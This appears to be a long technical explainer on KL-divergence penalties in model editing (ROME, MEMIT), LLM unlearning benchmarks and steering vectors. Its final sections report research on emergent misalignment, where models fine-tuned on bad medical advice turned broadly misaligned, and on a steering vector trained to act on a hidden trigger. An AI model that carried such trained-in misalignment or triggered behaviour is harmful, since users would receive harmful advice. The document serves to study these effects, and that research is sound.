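The second step finds the value v\*. The weights stay frozen while an optimizer searches for a vector z to substitute for the block's output at the subject's last token. It minimizes

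$$L(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\ln P_z\big(o^* \mid x_j + p\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P_0(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

P_z is the model's next-token distribution with z in place, and P₀ is the unmodified model's. The first term rewards a high probability for the new answer o\* ("Paris") after random texts x_j followed by the edit prompt p ("The Space Needle is in the city of"). The second term is the KL penalty on p′, the prompt "{subject} is a".

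The third step writes the new pair into W:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{v^* - Wk^*}{k^{*\top} C^{-1} k^*}\,\big(C^{-1}k^*\big)^{\top}$$

The matrix C is the uncentered covariance of the keys, estimated from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. The new matrix maps k\* exactly to v\*. Of all matrices that do this, it changes the outputs for the Wikipedia keys least, measured by the sum of squared changes.

### Protection for the subject and for other associations

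A GPT model processes text from left to right, so the key at the last token of "Space Needle" is the same whether the sentence goes on to the tower's city or its height. The model therefore uses the new value v\* in every statement about the Space Needle. If v\* only had to produce "Paris", the optimizer could choose a vector that also makes the model treat the tower as a museum or a restaurant.

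The prompt "{subject} is a" suits this purpose because a natural next word is the subject's category. Meng and colleagues write that the term "helps preserve the model's understanding of the subject's essence". Reverse KL also suits the purpose, because it heavily penalizes the edited model for favoring a category that was unlikely before the edit. The tower's height, architect and age can change without much effect on the penalty because the prompt does not elicit them.

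The KL term doesn't directly protect other subjects, because the search never runs the model on prompts about them. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) apply ROME to a model with no feed-forward blocks. They illustrate the search for v\* with an edit about Emmanuel Macron that should leave Joe Biden linked to the United States. ROME's published objective doesn't test Biden's link, which depends on the third step and the matrix C.

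For any other key k, the third step changes the output by

$$\big(v^* - Wk^*\big)\,\frac{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}$$

Suppose keys have two components and the first is about ten times as large as the second in typical text, so that C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Let k\* be (1, 1). ROME changes the value for the key (1, 0) by 1% of the change it makes for k\*, and the value for (0, 1) by 99%. A plain update along k\* would change each by 50%. Because the first component is much larger in typical text, ROME's total squared change over the sample is about 25 times smaller than the plain update's.

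The total squared change is also proportional to the squared length of v\* − Wk\*, so the KL term indirectly helps other subjects if it keeps v\* closer to the old value. The covariance limits changes in one block's outputs, but a small change there can alter a prediction if later layers are sensitive to it.

At least one public implementation of ROME measures the divergence at a different token position from the one in the equation. The code runs the model on "{subject} is a" but reads the next-token distribution at the subject's last token. The words "is a" come after that position, so they have no effect on the result. The penalty therefore applies to the model's predictions for the word right after the subject's name, which will often be a verb or a comma and reveals little about the subject's category.

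### The KL factor in print and in use

In their appendix, Meng and colleagues report running the search for at most 20 steps, with a learning rate of 0.5 and a weight decay of 0.0015, and stopping early once the total loss reaches 0.05. They set the KL factor to 100 and call it the λ in the objective, but the printed objective has no λ.

Later papers use a factor 1,600 times smaller. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) lists 0.0625 for ROME on GPT-J and LLaMA, and *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) lists the same value for GPT-2 XL and Llama3-8B. Both credit their settings to Meng and colleagues and give a weight decay of 0.5, over 300 times the printed value.

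Both numbers most likely come from the configuration files released with ROME's code. The project's README, *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)*, points to the GPT-2 XL file as an example for people adding new methods. It is unclear why the numbers differ from the printed ones. A change in how the code scales the two terms could explain the difference, but a single misprint could not, because the KL factor fell while the weight decay rose.

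The two factors, 100 and 0.0625, give very different penalties. Suppose an edit whose subject is a video game raises the probability of "software" after "{subject} is a" from 0.001 to 0.5, and the other tokens' probabilities shrink in proportion. Reverse KL is then about 2.8 nats. A factor of 100 adds 276 to the loss, which no gain on the target could offset. A factor of 0.0625 adds 0.17, about as much as the loss would rise if the new answer's probability fell from 100% to 84%.

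The factor also determines how much drift the early stop allows. With a factor of 100, the total loss can reach 0.05 only if the divergence is at most 0.0005 nats. With a factor of 0.0625, the search can stop with a divergence of up to 0.8 nats. If the published scores came from the smaller factor, the KL term may have had little influence on them.

### Results on CounterFact

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their dataset of 21,919 false statements to insert. One record places Gazi University in Glasgow instead of Ankara. The record also includes ten prompts about other organizations in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent, to test whether the edit damages related facts. The neighborhood score is the share of such prompts on which the true answer stays more probable than the inserted one. The results below are for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records, and the middle columns give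 the share of prompts on which the inserted answer is more probable than the true one.

| Method | Edit prompt | Paraphrases | Neighborhood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Norm-constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| MEND trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

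ROME lost 2.7 points on similar subjects and still produced the new fact when the prompt was reworded. Norm-constrained fine-tuning, which caps how far each weight can move, lost 7.8 points and often failed on paraphrases. On the larger GPT-J, fine-tuning with this cap and no KL term protected similar subjects about as well as ROME did. Its neighborhood score was 78.6 against ROME's 78.9, a difference well within the margin of error. But ROME scored 99.1% on paraphrases, against 47.9% for fine-tuning.

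MEND scored low even though its training includes a KL locality loss. The version trained on CounterFact gave the inserted answer for nearly every similar subject. A plausible explanation is that its locality examples included few subjects close to the edited one, so training rarely penalized this error. MEND also edits different layers, which may be part of the reason.

Fifteen volunteers compared passages written after 50 different edits by ROME and by norm-constrained fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but 1.3 times less likely to rate it as more fluent. The automatic fluency scores were almost the same, at 621.9 for ROME and 621.4 for fine-tuning. This score is based on the variety of word pairs and triples, so it falls when text becomes repetitive, but not necessarily when sentences are varied and awkward.

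### Why random facts did not reveal the damage

Nearly every editor looked safe on the older benchmark, zsRE (Zero-Shot Relation Extraction). Meng and colleagues used 10,000 of its records, each of which pairs an edit with one unrelated question. For example, one record pairs an edit to the year the Panzer 58 tank entered service with a question about when the Wave Hill walk-off ended. Plain fine-tuning of GPT-2 XL lowered accuracy on the unrelated questions by one point, the largest drop among the seven editors.

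On zsRE, KE (Knowledge Editor), which trains a network to predict weight changes, scored slightly higher than the unedited model. Its weakness was not apparent from that score but appeared on CounterFact, where its neighborhood score was 30.9, lower than that of plain fine-tuning.

Meng and colleagues explain that zsRE draws its unrelated questions from a very large space of facts, while damage is most likely on closely related subjects. This fits ROME's update formula, in which the change in output for another key depends on that key's overlap with k\*. The overlap will usually be small for a randomly chosen subject, so a benchmark with one random question per edit will seldom test a subject that the edit disturbed.

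Low starting accuracy adds to the problem, because the unedited model already gets three quarters of the zsRE questions wrong and accuracy does not change when one wrong answer replaces another. Accuracy also stays the same when a correct answer becomes less probable but still ranks first.

Part of the difference between the benchmarks comes from the edits. zsRE inserts true facts, while CounterFact inserts false ones to which the model assigns low probability, and these probably require larger changes. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the test questions, but it shows that a good score on random facts is weak evidence of safety.

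### Essence drift in two edits

Meng and colleagues give sample texts for four hand-picked edits, one of which places Liberty Island in Scotland. After ROME made this edit, GPT-2 XL generated text that included Loch Lomond in the island's surroundings, combining the new location with information about Scottish lakes. After norm-constrained fine-tuning, the model described a campus that is home to the University of Edinburgh's medical school. They call this change from island to university essence drift, and consider it hard to detect with metrics but easier to spot by reading the text.

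ROME also caused drift in an edit that changed the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft. In one passage from GPT-2 XL, Microsoft had used Sonic Drift 2 for years "as a standard for Microsoft Office". In another, Sonic Drift 2 was still a game, under development at a studio led by a former Microsoft employee.

After plain fine-tuning, the model almost never described Sonic Drift 2 as a game, and in one passage it described it as a Windows 8 application. MEND did best on this edit, with the model describing a Microsoft game with good graphics. GPT-J still described Sonic Drift 2 as a game after a ROME edit, and Meng and colleagues suggest that the larger model's greater memory capacity may explain this.

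The model drifted after the ROME edit even though the objective included a penalty against drift. The penalty covers only one next-token distribution, so a model can continue "Sonic Drift 2 is a" with "racing" and still write about office software after "Sonic Drift 2 is sold by". Alternatively, the target loss may have outweighed the penalty, leaving the divergence high. Meng and colleagues do not report the divergence for this edit, so either explanation is possible.

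It is also hard to say where drift begins. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, ROME's model called the tower "the symbol of Rome" and placed it across from St. Peter's Basilica. Both statements follow reasonably well from the edit, whereas a medical school on Liberty Island does not follow from a move to Scotland.

### How much the term contributes

None of the CounterFact scores measures essence drift. The neighborhood score is based on other subjects, which the KL term affects only indirectly. The consistency score compares text about the edited subject with Wikipedia articles about things that share the new property. For Sonic Drift 2, those articles would be about Microsoft products, so text that describes the game as office software might score higher.

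Meng and colleagues do not report results for ROME without the KL term or with a different essence prompt. They varied the layer and token of the edit, and the random texts used to compute the key. Without those texts, ROME's overall score, which combines scores for edit success, paraphrases and neighborhood prompts, fell from 89.2 to 86.1. Using longer texts or more of them made almost no difference.

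The published scores therefore measure the effect of the whole method, including the choice of layer, the covariance and the weight decay. A direct test of the essence term would set λ to zero, keep everything else fixed, and compare what the edited models write about the subject on prompts other than "{subject} is a".

### The term in later editors

MEMIT, ROME's successor for inserting many facts at once, keeps the KL term. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* lists a KL factor of 0.0625 for both methods, with MEMIT inserting ten facts per edit across layers 3 to 8. Other MEMIT settings differ from ROME's, including a learning rate of 0.2 and a much lower weight decay of 0.003.

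*Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* introduces JEEP, which edits a lower and a higher group of layers. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) follows JEEP's public code in setting the KL factor to 0.0625 for the lower group and zero for the higher one. This would make sense if the lower layers supply most of what the model knows about a subject, as Meng and colleagues' experiments with restored activations suggest. The settings alone don't show whether removing the term in the higher layers does any harm.

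The factor varies across settings. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) sets it to 3 when applying ROME to a small model trained on synthetic data, and stops the search as soon as the model predicts the new answer.

*Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) uses a similar stopping rule for long series of edits, along with a norm constraint. The search ends a fixed number of steps after the new answer becomes the most probable token. In its experiments with the editor EMMET on CounterFact, that number was one for GPT-2 XL and zero for two Llama models. ROME's threshold of 0.05 requires an average probability of about 95% for the new answer, but a token can rank first with a much lower probability. Stopping sooner should leave v\* closer to the old value, which may limit essence drift without an essence prompt.

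*Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) still configures its models with settings from the ROME repository, though it raised the number of gradient steps to 50 for GPT-2 Large. It tests both the edited facts and facts that correlate with them.

Other recent work strengthens the protection of stored associations instead. *HoReN* (2026) compares its method with ROME and with AlphaEdit, an editor designed for long sequences of edits. AlphaEdit restricts the weight update to a subspace that leaves the outputs for a set of preserved representations exactly the same, whereas ROME's covariance only keeps changes to such outputs small. Even an exact guarantee doesn't cover other statements about the edited subject, because they share the key whose value the edit has to change.

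## KL and cross-entropy retain losses in unlearning

ROME's essence prompt, "{subject} is a", has no single correct continuation, so the unmodified model's distribution is the only available target. Unlearning uses full retain texts, which contain the next token at every position, so practitioners can choose between the KL penalty and cross-entropy, the ordinary prediction loss on those texts.

### The two gradients

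Let z_w be the logit of token w, p_w its probability under the modified model, and y the token that actually comes next. The cross-entropy loss is −ln p_y, which equals −z_y + ln Σ exp(z_w). Its derivative with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_w}\big(-\ln p_y\big) = p_w - \mathbf{1}[w = y]$$

The last term, called a one-hot target, is one for the actual next token and zero for every other token. Forward KL is, apart from a constant, the same loss averaged over all possible next tokens, each weighted by its probability p₀ under the unmodified model. Averaging the one-hot targets with these weights gives p₀, so the forward KL gradient is p_w − p₀(w), as given earlier.

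Suppose the unmodified model gives the actual next word a probability of 0.6 and a synonym 0.3, and unlearning then shifts 0.2 of probability from the actual word to the synonym. If the loss has a negative gradient with respect to a word's logit, the next step raises that logit.

| Token | Probability before and after damage | Cross-entropy gradient before and after | KL gradient before and after |
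|---|---|---|---|
| Actual next word | 0.6, 0.4 | −0.4, −0.6 | 0, −0.2 |
| Synonym | 0.3, 0.5 | +0.3, +0.5 | 0, +0.2 |
| All others | 0.1, 0.1 | +0.1, +0.1 | 0, 0 |

Even before unlearning does any damage, cross-entropy shifts probability from the synonym to the actual word, and it keeps doing so until the actual word has a probability of one. The KL penalty has no effect until the distribution moves, and it stops once the word's probability is back at 0.6.

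If the retain texts were sampled from the original model, cross-entropy would not change an undamaged model on average, because the one-hot targets would average to p₀. Texts from other sources differ from the model's predictions, so cross-entropy trains the model toward them. If the retain set is small and the optimizer makes many passes over it, the model can also memorize it. Accuracy on the retain texts may then rise while the model gets worse elsewhere.

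The KL penalty takes more compute because it needs the unmodified model's distribution at every retain position. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, point out that one can compute these distributions once and store them on disk, which avoids keeping a second model in memory.

### TOFU's KL objective

Maini and colleagues included both retain losses among the four methods they tested on TOFU. Their KL version minimizes

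$$-L(F,\theta) + \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{s \in R}\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{i=2}^{|s|}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid s_{<i})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid s_{<i})\big)$$

L(F, θ) is the ordinary prediction loss on the forget set F, and the minus sign makes the optimizer increase it, which is called gradient ascent. The second term is the forward KL averaged over the positions of each retain text s, and its weight is fixed at one.

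In practice the sum covers only a sample of the retain set. The training procedure draws one random retain example for each forget example, so that computation scales with the size of the forget set. TOFU has 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. When the task is to forget 5% of them, an epoch uses 200 forget pairs and at most 200 of the 3,800 retain pairs. Five epochs therefore use at most about a quarter of the retain set.

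The results date from early 2024 and are now mostly of historical interest. Maini and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5 after fine-tuning both on all the authors. Their forget quality is the p-value of a test comparing the unlearned model with one that never saw the forget set. A value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference between the two models. Their model utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores on the other authors, real authors and world facts, so one score near zero pulls the result close to zero.

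When the task was to forget 1% of the data, utility stayed fairly stable, but forget quality never rose above 0.01 on Llama or 0.001 on Phi. With larger forget sets, every method caused a severe loss of utility on Phi. The four methods differed as follows:

- Gradient ascent, which has no retain loss, reached high forget quality on the 5% task but left models with low utility. Maini and colleagues warn that a model producing gibberish can also score well on forget quality.
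- Gradient difference, which adds cross-entropy on the retain set, did better than gradient ascent alone.
- KL minimization, the objective above, also broke down in some runs. After two epochs, one Llama model answered a question about an author's future with a phrase that ended in "running running running".
- Preference optimization trains the model to answer "I don't know" and adds cross-entropy on the retain set. Like gradient difference, it first lost much of its utility and then regained some while forget quality fell.

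TOFU may also make the two retain losses look more alike than they are. After fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B reproduced the reference answers almost word for word, with an overlap score of 0.98 out of 1. Its distribution before unlearning, which is the KL target, was therefore probably already close to the one-hot target of cross-entropy, leaving little for the model to learn from cross-entropy. The two targets differ much more for an ordinary model, which answers many retain questions wrongly.

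### The G-effect study

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, compare retain losses by their gradients. (This is a different group from the one behind FishBack.) They define the G-effect of a loss L at a given training step as

$$e = \nabla_\theta R(D;\theta)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

where R is the model's prediction loss on a set of texts D. A small gradient step on L with learning rate η changes R by about −ηe. A positive G-effect on retain texts therefore means that the step improves the model's predictions there, and a negative one means that it damages them. On forget texts, a strongly negative value is the goal.

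Wang and colleagues computed the G-effect while training Llama-2-7B to unlearn 5% of the TOFU authors over about 60 steps. For the forget loss they used NPO (negative preference optimization), which gives a text less weight as its probability falls. They combined it with three retain losses: cross-entropy, KL, and a penalty on changes in the hidden activations. The hidden-activation penalty had an unstable G-effect, so they advise against using it. Cross-entropy and KL both helped, and they recommend KL as the default because its G-effect was stronger than cross-entropy's.

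This is weak evidence for KL, because a stronger G-effect does not necessarily mean better protection. Doubling a loss doubles its G-effect, and the study added each retain loss without a tunable weight. R is also a cross-entropy loss. If the retain loss uses the same texts as R, the cross-entropy gradient points in the direction that lowers R fastest, so at the same model parameters KL can have a larger G-effect only if its gradient is longer. The reported advantage could come from this difference in scale, from differences between the training and measurement texts, or from the different paths the model parameters took during training. Comparing KL and cross-entropy with a tuned weight on each would be more informative.

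The study's benchmark of forget losses used a KL penalty throughout, but the results still varied widely. On the 10% task, NPO lowered Llama's model utility from 0.63 to 0.51. Extraction strength, which is higher when the model can complete an answer from a smaller part of it, fell from 0.83 to 0.13 on retain questions. The penalty therefore did not preserve most of the model's detailed recall.

### Forget losses without a lower limit

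A retain loss can fail to protect a model if the forget loss has no lower bound. Gradient ascent minimizes ln p for each forget token, and lowering p from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻²⁰ still improves the objective by 23 nats. A ruined model that spreads its probability evenly over 32,000 tokens has a forward KL of at most 10.4 nats per position. With a fixed penalty weight, further forgetting can therefore lower the total loss even if it ruins the model. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, gradient ascent with a KL penalty reduced model utility to zero on the 5% and 10% tasks. With the same penalty, a version that multiplies each token's loss by a power of its probability, so that the gradient shrinks as the token becomes unlikely, kept utility at 0.64 and 0.62.

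### Forward or reverse KL

Unlearning papers differ in the direction of the KL penalty. TOFU's formula is forward KL, while the formula in the G-effect study is reverse KL, with the modified model as the first argument. *Unlearning What Matters* (Wu and Zhou, 2026) describes forward KL as the standard choice and cites both works for it. Its method applies the forget loss mainly to the tokens that carry the unwanted knowledge and adds forward KL on retain texts with a weight of 0.1.

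They argue for forward KL because it penalizes the modified model for giving low probability to tokens the original was confident about, and because it directly bounds the drift in the model's outputs. The second reason also applies to reverse KL, since a low KL in either direction limits how far the probabilities can have moved. The first reason is stronger, and the gradients support it. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.01 and one other token gains the difference, the gradient on the first token's logit is 0.98 in size under forward KL and only 0.09 under reverse KL. Forward KL is therefore much better at restoring a correct answer that unlearning has suppressed.

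Reverse KL has the advantage when the model starts to favor tokens that were previously very unlikely. In the earlier example, where a token rises from one in a million to one half, the gradient on that token is 3.5 under reverse KL and 0.5 under forward KL. Repetitive gibberish probably involves this kind of change. Both failures occur in unlearning, so the argument from confident tokens does not settle the choice. The main experiments by Wu and Zhou all use forward KL, so they do not compare it with reverse KL. The choice hardly matters when the drift is small.

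### Jensen-Shannon divergence

Singh and colleagues replace KL with the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which treats the two distributions alike. It compares each of them with their average M:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

JSD can never exceed ln 2, about 0.69 nats. For the earlier change from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.99, 0.01), it is 0.19 nats, less than a third of the KL in either direction. For small changes, JSD is about a quarter of either KL, because each distribution is half as far from the average as from the other distribution. A JSD penalty with weight λ therefore acts like a KL penalty with weight λ/4 while changes are small.

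The unlearning method JensUn uses Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) for both parts of the objective. On the retain set, it compares the modified and unmodified models at every token position. On the forget set, it compares the modified model with a one-hot target that spells out "No idea". The forget loss therefore has a minimum of zero, reached when the model always gives this answer.

The theoretical argument for JensUn concerns the forget loss. Let q be the model's probability for the next token of the refusal. Summing the absolute gradients over all logits gives 2(1 − q) for a KL forget loss and q(1 − q) ln((1 + q)/q) for a JSD forget loss. If q starts at 0.001, the sums are about 2.0 and 0.007. The KL and JSD retain losses both have zero gradient at the start, so nothing opposes the large forget gradient from KL. Singh and colleagues found that with KL, response quality fell early and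 did not recover. With JSD, the forget and retain gradients stayed similar in size throughout training.

However, Singh and colleagues use AdamW, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so a small gradient does not necessarily produce a small step. The balance between the two gradients later in training may matter more than their size at the start.

JSD's upper limit also makes it poor at repairing severe damage when it is used as a retain loss. In the example where a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.01, the gradient on that token's logit is 0.02 under JSD, about 40 times smaller than under forward KL. JensUn may avoid this problem because its gentle forget loss seldom causes such damage.

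### Comparing the retain losses on real facts

Singh and colleagues tested these methods on Less Prominent Facts (LPF), their dataset of questions about five historical topics, including the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars. Unlike TOFU, it covers facts that models learned in ordinary training. LPF has 100 forget questions, 400 retain questions for training and 100 held-out retain questions on neighboring topics.

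The table gives results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A forget question counts as remembered if the model correctly answers any rewording of it, including versions preceded by other questions and answers. For the win rate, another language model compares the unlearned model's answers to 300 general instructions with the original model's answers, so 0.50 means equal quality.

| Method | Retain loss | Forget accuracy | Held-out retain accuracy | Win rate |
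|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 76.0% | 60.1% | 0.50 |
| Gradient difference | Cross-entropy | 2.0% | 46.8% | 0.22 |
| NPO | Cross-entropy | 6.0% | 44.8% | 0.27 |
| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | Cross-entropy | 32.0% | 50.4% | 0.10 |
| KL-Div | KL | 1.0% | 51.3% | 0.36 |
| JensUn | JSD | 0.0% | 56.0% | 0.48 |

KL-Div forgot slightly more than gradient difference and kept more of both kinds of utility. JensUn did better than both on all three measures. Most of these differences do not show up on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where all five unlearned models scored between 57.5% and 58.1% and the original scored 59.6%. Singh and colleagues attribute the low win rates of gradient difference and KL-Div largely to answers that repeat single tokens.

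The table compares whole methods, so it does not isolate the effect of the retain loss. Gradient difference uses gradient ascent to forget, while KL-Div trains the model toward the "No idea" target. KL-Div also used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, about a third of the rate for the other two. KL-Div and JensUn both gave their retain terms a weight of 0.5. If both implementations average over tokens in the same way, JensUn's retain penalty is about four times weaker for small drifts. JensUn's better utility therefore probably comes more from its forget loss than from its retain loss. A direct test would keep the forget loss fixed and change only the retain loss.

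In another set of runs, models were trained for 60 epochs on the original questions, without the rewordings used in the main runs. These models showed the memorization that the cross-entropy gradient predicts.

| Method | Accuracy on retain training questions | Accuracy on held-out retain questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.6% | 60.1% |
| Gradient difference | 58.9% | 48.8% |
| SimNPO | 70.2% | 45.4% |
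| JensUn | 49.2% | 50.4% |

Gradient difference and SimNPO improved on the questions they trained on and got worse on neighboring ones. Increasing the weight of the cross-entropy term in gradient difference from 0.5 to 0.98 raised training accuracy to 84.4%, but the win rate never exceeded 0.31. JensUn's training accuracy stayed between 48.8% and 50.3% as its retain weight rose from 0.5 to 5, as expected from a loss that only penalizes departures from the original distribution. NPO also uses cross-entropy, but its accuracy on the training questions fell to 16.4%, so a cross-entropy retain loss does not guarantee that the model stays accurate even on the questions it trains on.

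The ranking of KL and cross-entropy also depends on the measure. In the 60-epoch setting, the model trained with KL-Div answered only 22.1% of the retain training questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for gradient difference, which uses cross-entropy. But KL-Div had the higher win rate on ordinary instructions, at 0.35 against 0.21. The 58.9% also overstates how much the model retained, because it includes answers the model learned during unlearning.

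JensUn's advantage was smaller on RWKU, a benchmark about famous people. JensUn lowered accuracy on related facts from about 60% to between 41% and 42%, depending on the question format, while gradient difference lowered it to between 36% and 40%. The retain texts in training were about different people from those in the test, and JSD did not prevent the large drop on related facts.

JensUn's forgetting was also harder to reverse. When Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned LPF models on unrelated facts, forget accuracy rose from 1% to 40% for KL-Div but only from 0% to 3% for JensUn. When they fine-tuned on the LPF retain set instead, it reached 51% for KL-Div and 23% for JensUn. Doubling the number of unlearning steps lowered JensUn's figure to 3% but left KL-Div's at 51%.

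Results also differ on how badly gradient ascent with a KL penalty fails. Wu and Zhou report a model utility of 0.51 on Llama-2-7B when forgetting 10% of TOFU, while Wang and colleagues report zero. Wu and Zhou's smaller penalty weight cannot easily explain their better result, since it gives less protection. The two experiments may have used different tasks. Before unlearning, Wu and Zhou's model has a forget quality of −7.0 on a logarithmic scale, which is closer to the −7.6 that Wang and colleagues list for the 1% task than to their −44.5 for the 10% task. Wang and colleagues' gradient ascent run on the 1% task also kept a utility of 0.54.

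## Steering vectors trained with a KL penalty

A KL penalty can narrow a steering vector's effect even though the vector shifts the activations by the same amount on every prompt. The later layers respond nonlinearly to the shift, so the same vector can change the output greatly in some contexts and hardly at all in others. A penalty on the contexts where the output should stay the same favors such vectors. MISVO does not need this selectivity because it finds a new vector for each prompt, but a vector meant for general use does.

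### How a constant vector can have a conditional effect

Suppose a unit in a later layer outputs max(0, s − 3), where s is its input, and a positive output makes bad advice more likely. Without steering, s is 2 on medical prompts and 0 on all others, so the unit always outputs zero. A steering vector adds the same amount to s on every prompt.

| Amount added to s | Output on medical prompts | Output on other prompts |
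|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |

When the vector adds 2, the unit passes its threshold only on medical prompts, so the KL divergence on a retain set of other prompts is zero even though the vector is active on all of them. The effect is narrow only up to a certain strength. When the vector adds 4, bad advice becomes more likely on other prompts too.

Now suppose there is also a broad direction, along which a vector promotes bad advice on every prompt by an amount equal to its length. A vector of length 1 in this direction has the same effect on medical prompts as a vector of length 2 in the narrow direction. Training that starts at zero and uses only medical prompts will move the vector along the broad direction, because a small step along the narrow one leaves the unit below its threshold. A KL penalty on the other prompts penalizes movement along the broad direction.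 Real models mostly use smoother functions, so the gradient along the narrow direction would usually be small at the start rather than zero.

Attention can also make a steering vector's effect conditional. The model compares each token's query vector with the key vectors of earlier tokens to set how much information to take from each. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained a steering vector on Gemma 3 12B to make the model choose risky options when the prompt contained a trigger and safe options otherwise. They added the vector at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger. On new examples of the same kind, the model still followed the condition almost perfectly.

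Their tentative explanation is that the vector changes the last token's query to match the trigger's keys, which are absent when there is no trigger. In support of this, the trigger stopped working when they replaced the last token's queries in all layers with those of the unmodified model. The experiment needed no KL penalty because its training examples covered cases both with and without the trigger.

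A low-rank adapter (LoRA) adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix. What it adds to the layer's output can depend on the input, even without later layers. At rank 1 it has the same form as a rank-one edit, and *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) describes it as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight. In practice, what an adapter adds may vary little with the input. On several tasks, Wang, Engels and colleagues found that a trained adapter added nearly the same direction at every token they checked, including tokens from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar.

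### Training a narrowly misaligned model

Fine-tuning a language model on harmful examples from one field can make it misaligned in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A model trained on bad medical advice may defend extreme sexism or argue that AI systems are superior to people. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) used a KL penalty to train models that learned only the bad medical advice, then examined why ordinary training does not produce such models. The figures below come from Soligo and Turner's earlier research update, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, and may differ from the published ones.

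The project used Qwen2.5-14B, a 48-layer model, according to Model Organisms for EM, its collection of released models. The training data were 6,000 medical questions with subtly wrong answers, all written by GPT-4o. To measure general misalignment, the researchers asked open-ended questions on other subjects and had another language model judge the answers. After ordinary training, the model gave misaligned answers to about 40% of the general questions and bad advice on about 60% of the medical ones.

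Soligo and Turner first tried mixing good advice from other fields into the bad medical advice used for training. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. Misalignment on the general questions disappeared with one bad example for every twelve good ones, but at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

They then replaced the good advice with a KL penalty. For the retain set, GPT-4o rewrote each medical example in another field, such as finance, keeping the structure as similar as possible. Each example had a question, a correct answer and an incorrect one, and the penalty was applied to a mixture of correct and incorrect answers. With this penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

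The incorrect answers may be an important part of the retain set. Training on good advice covers only contexts in which the answer so far is sound, but a KL penalty on bad answers also covers contexts in which the answer has started to go wrong, and keeps the model from becoming more likely to continue that way. However, the penalty may also have worked better because it was stronger. The share of good examples limits how much protection data mixing gives, whereas the KL term had its own weight, which was one million for the most effective narrow steering vector.

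The method worked for a single steering vector, a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter, all at layer 24. The steering vector result is the most surprising. Dunefsky, who has trained steering vectors on single examples, argued in a forum comment that optimizing only a vector regularizes so strongly that less general solutions become much harder to learn. The experiment shows that a narrow solution exists even under this restriction, although training found it only with the penalty.

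A retain set can also make a model's misalignment look narrow when it is not. At lower penalty weights, some fine-tuned models gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, but became broadly misaligned when Soligo and Turner scaled up the trained parameters. Training had produced the general direction, but its magnitude was too small to affect the answers before scaling. At higher weights, scaling up did not cause broad misalignment, and they used only those solutions in their comparisons. Anyone who plans to vary a vector's strength after training should repeat the test at the highest strength they will use.

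They also tracked the steering vector during training at several penalty weights. A higher weight mainly reduced movement along the direction in which the vectors varied most. The top three directions together accounted for 79% of the variance but could not reproduce the misaligned behavior, so it would be wrong to call the first one "general misalignment".

Training without any penalty sometimes produced a narrow model when it ran for many epochs on very few examples, about four for a rank-1 adapter and 15 to 25 for a rank-32 adapter. But these models gave bad medical advice much less often, and in some cases all the misaligned answers were in Mandarin.

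### Efficiency and stability

Soligo and Turner measured efficiency by scaling each trained solution to a range of lengths and computing its loss on the medical training data. The narrow solution usually needed a greater length than the general solution to reach its lowest loss, and that loss was still higher. The threshold example behaves the same way, because part of the narrow vector's length only brings the unit up to its threshold.

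For stability, they replaced the trained parameters x with

$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon\,y$$

where y is random noise perpendicular to x and ε sets its share. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the general one. A threshold could explain this too. At ε = 0.5, the component along x shrinks by 13%. In the invented example, this reduces the broad vector's effect on medical prompts by 13%, but the narrow vector's effect by 27%.

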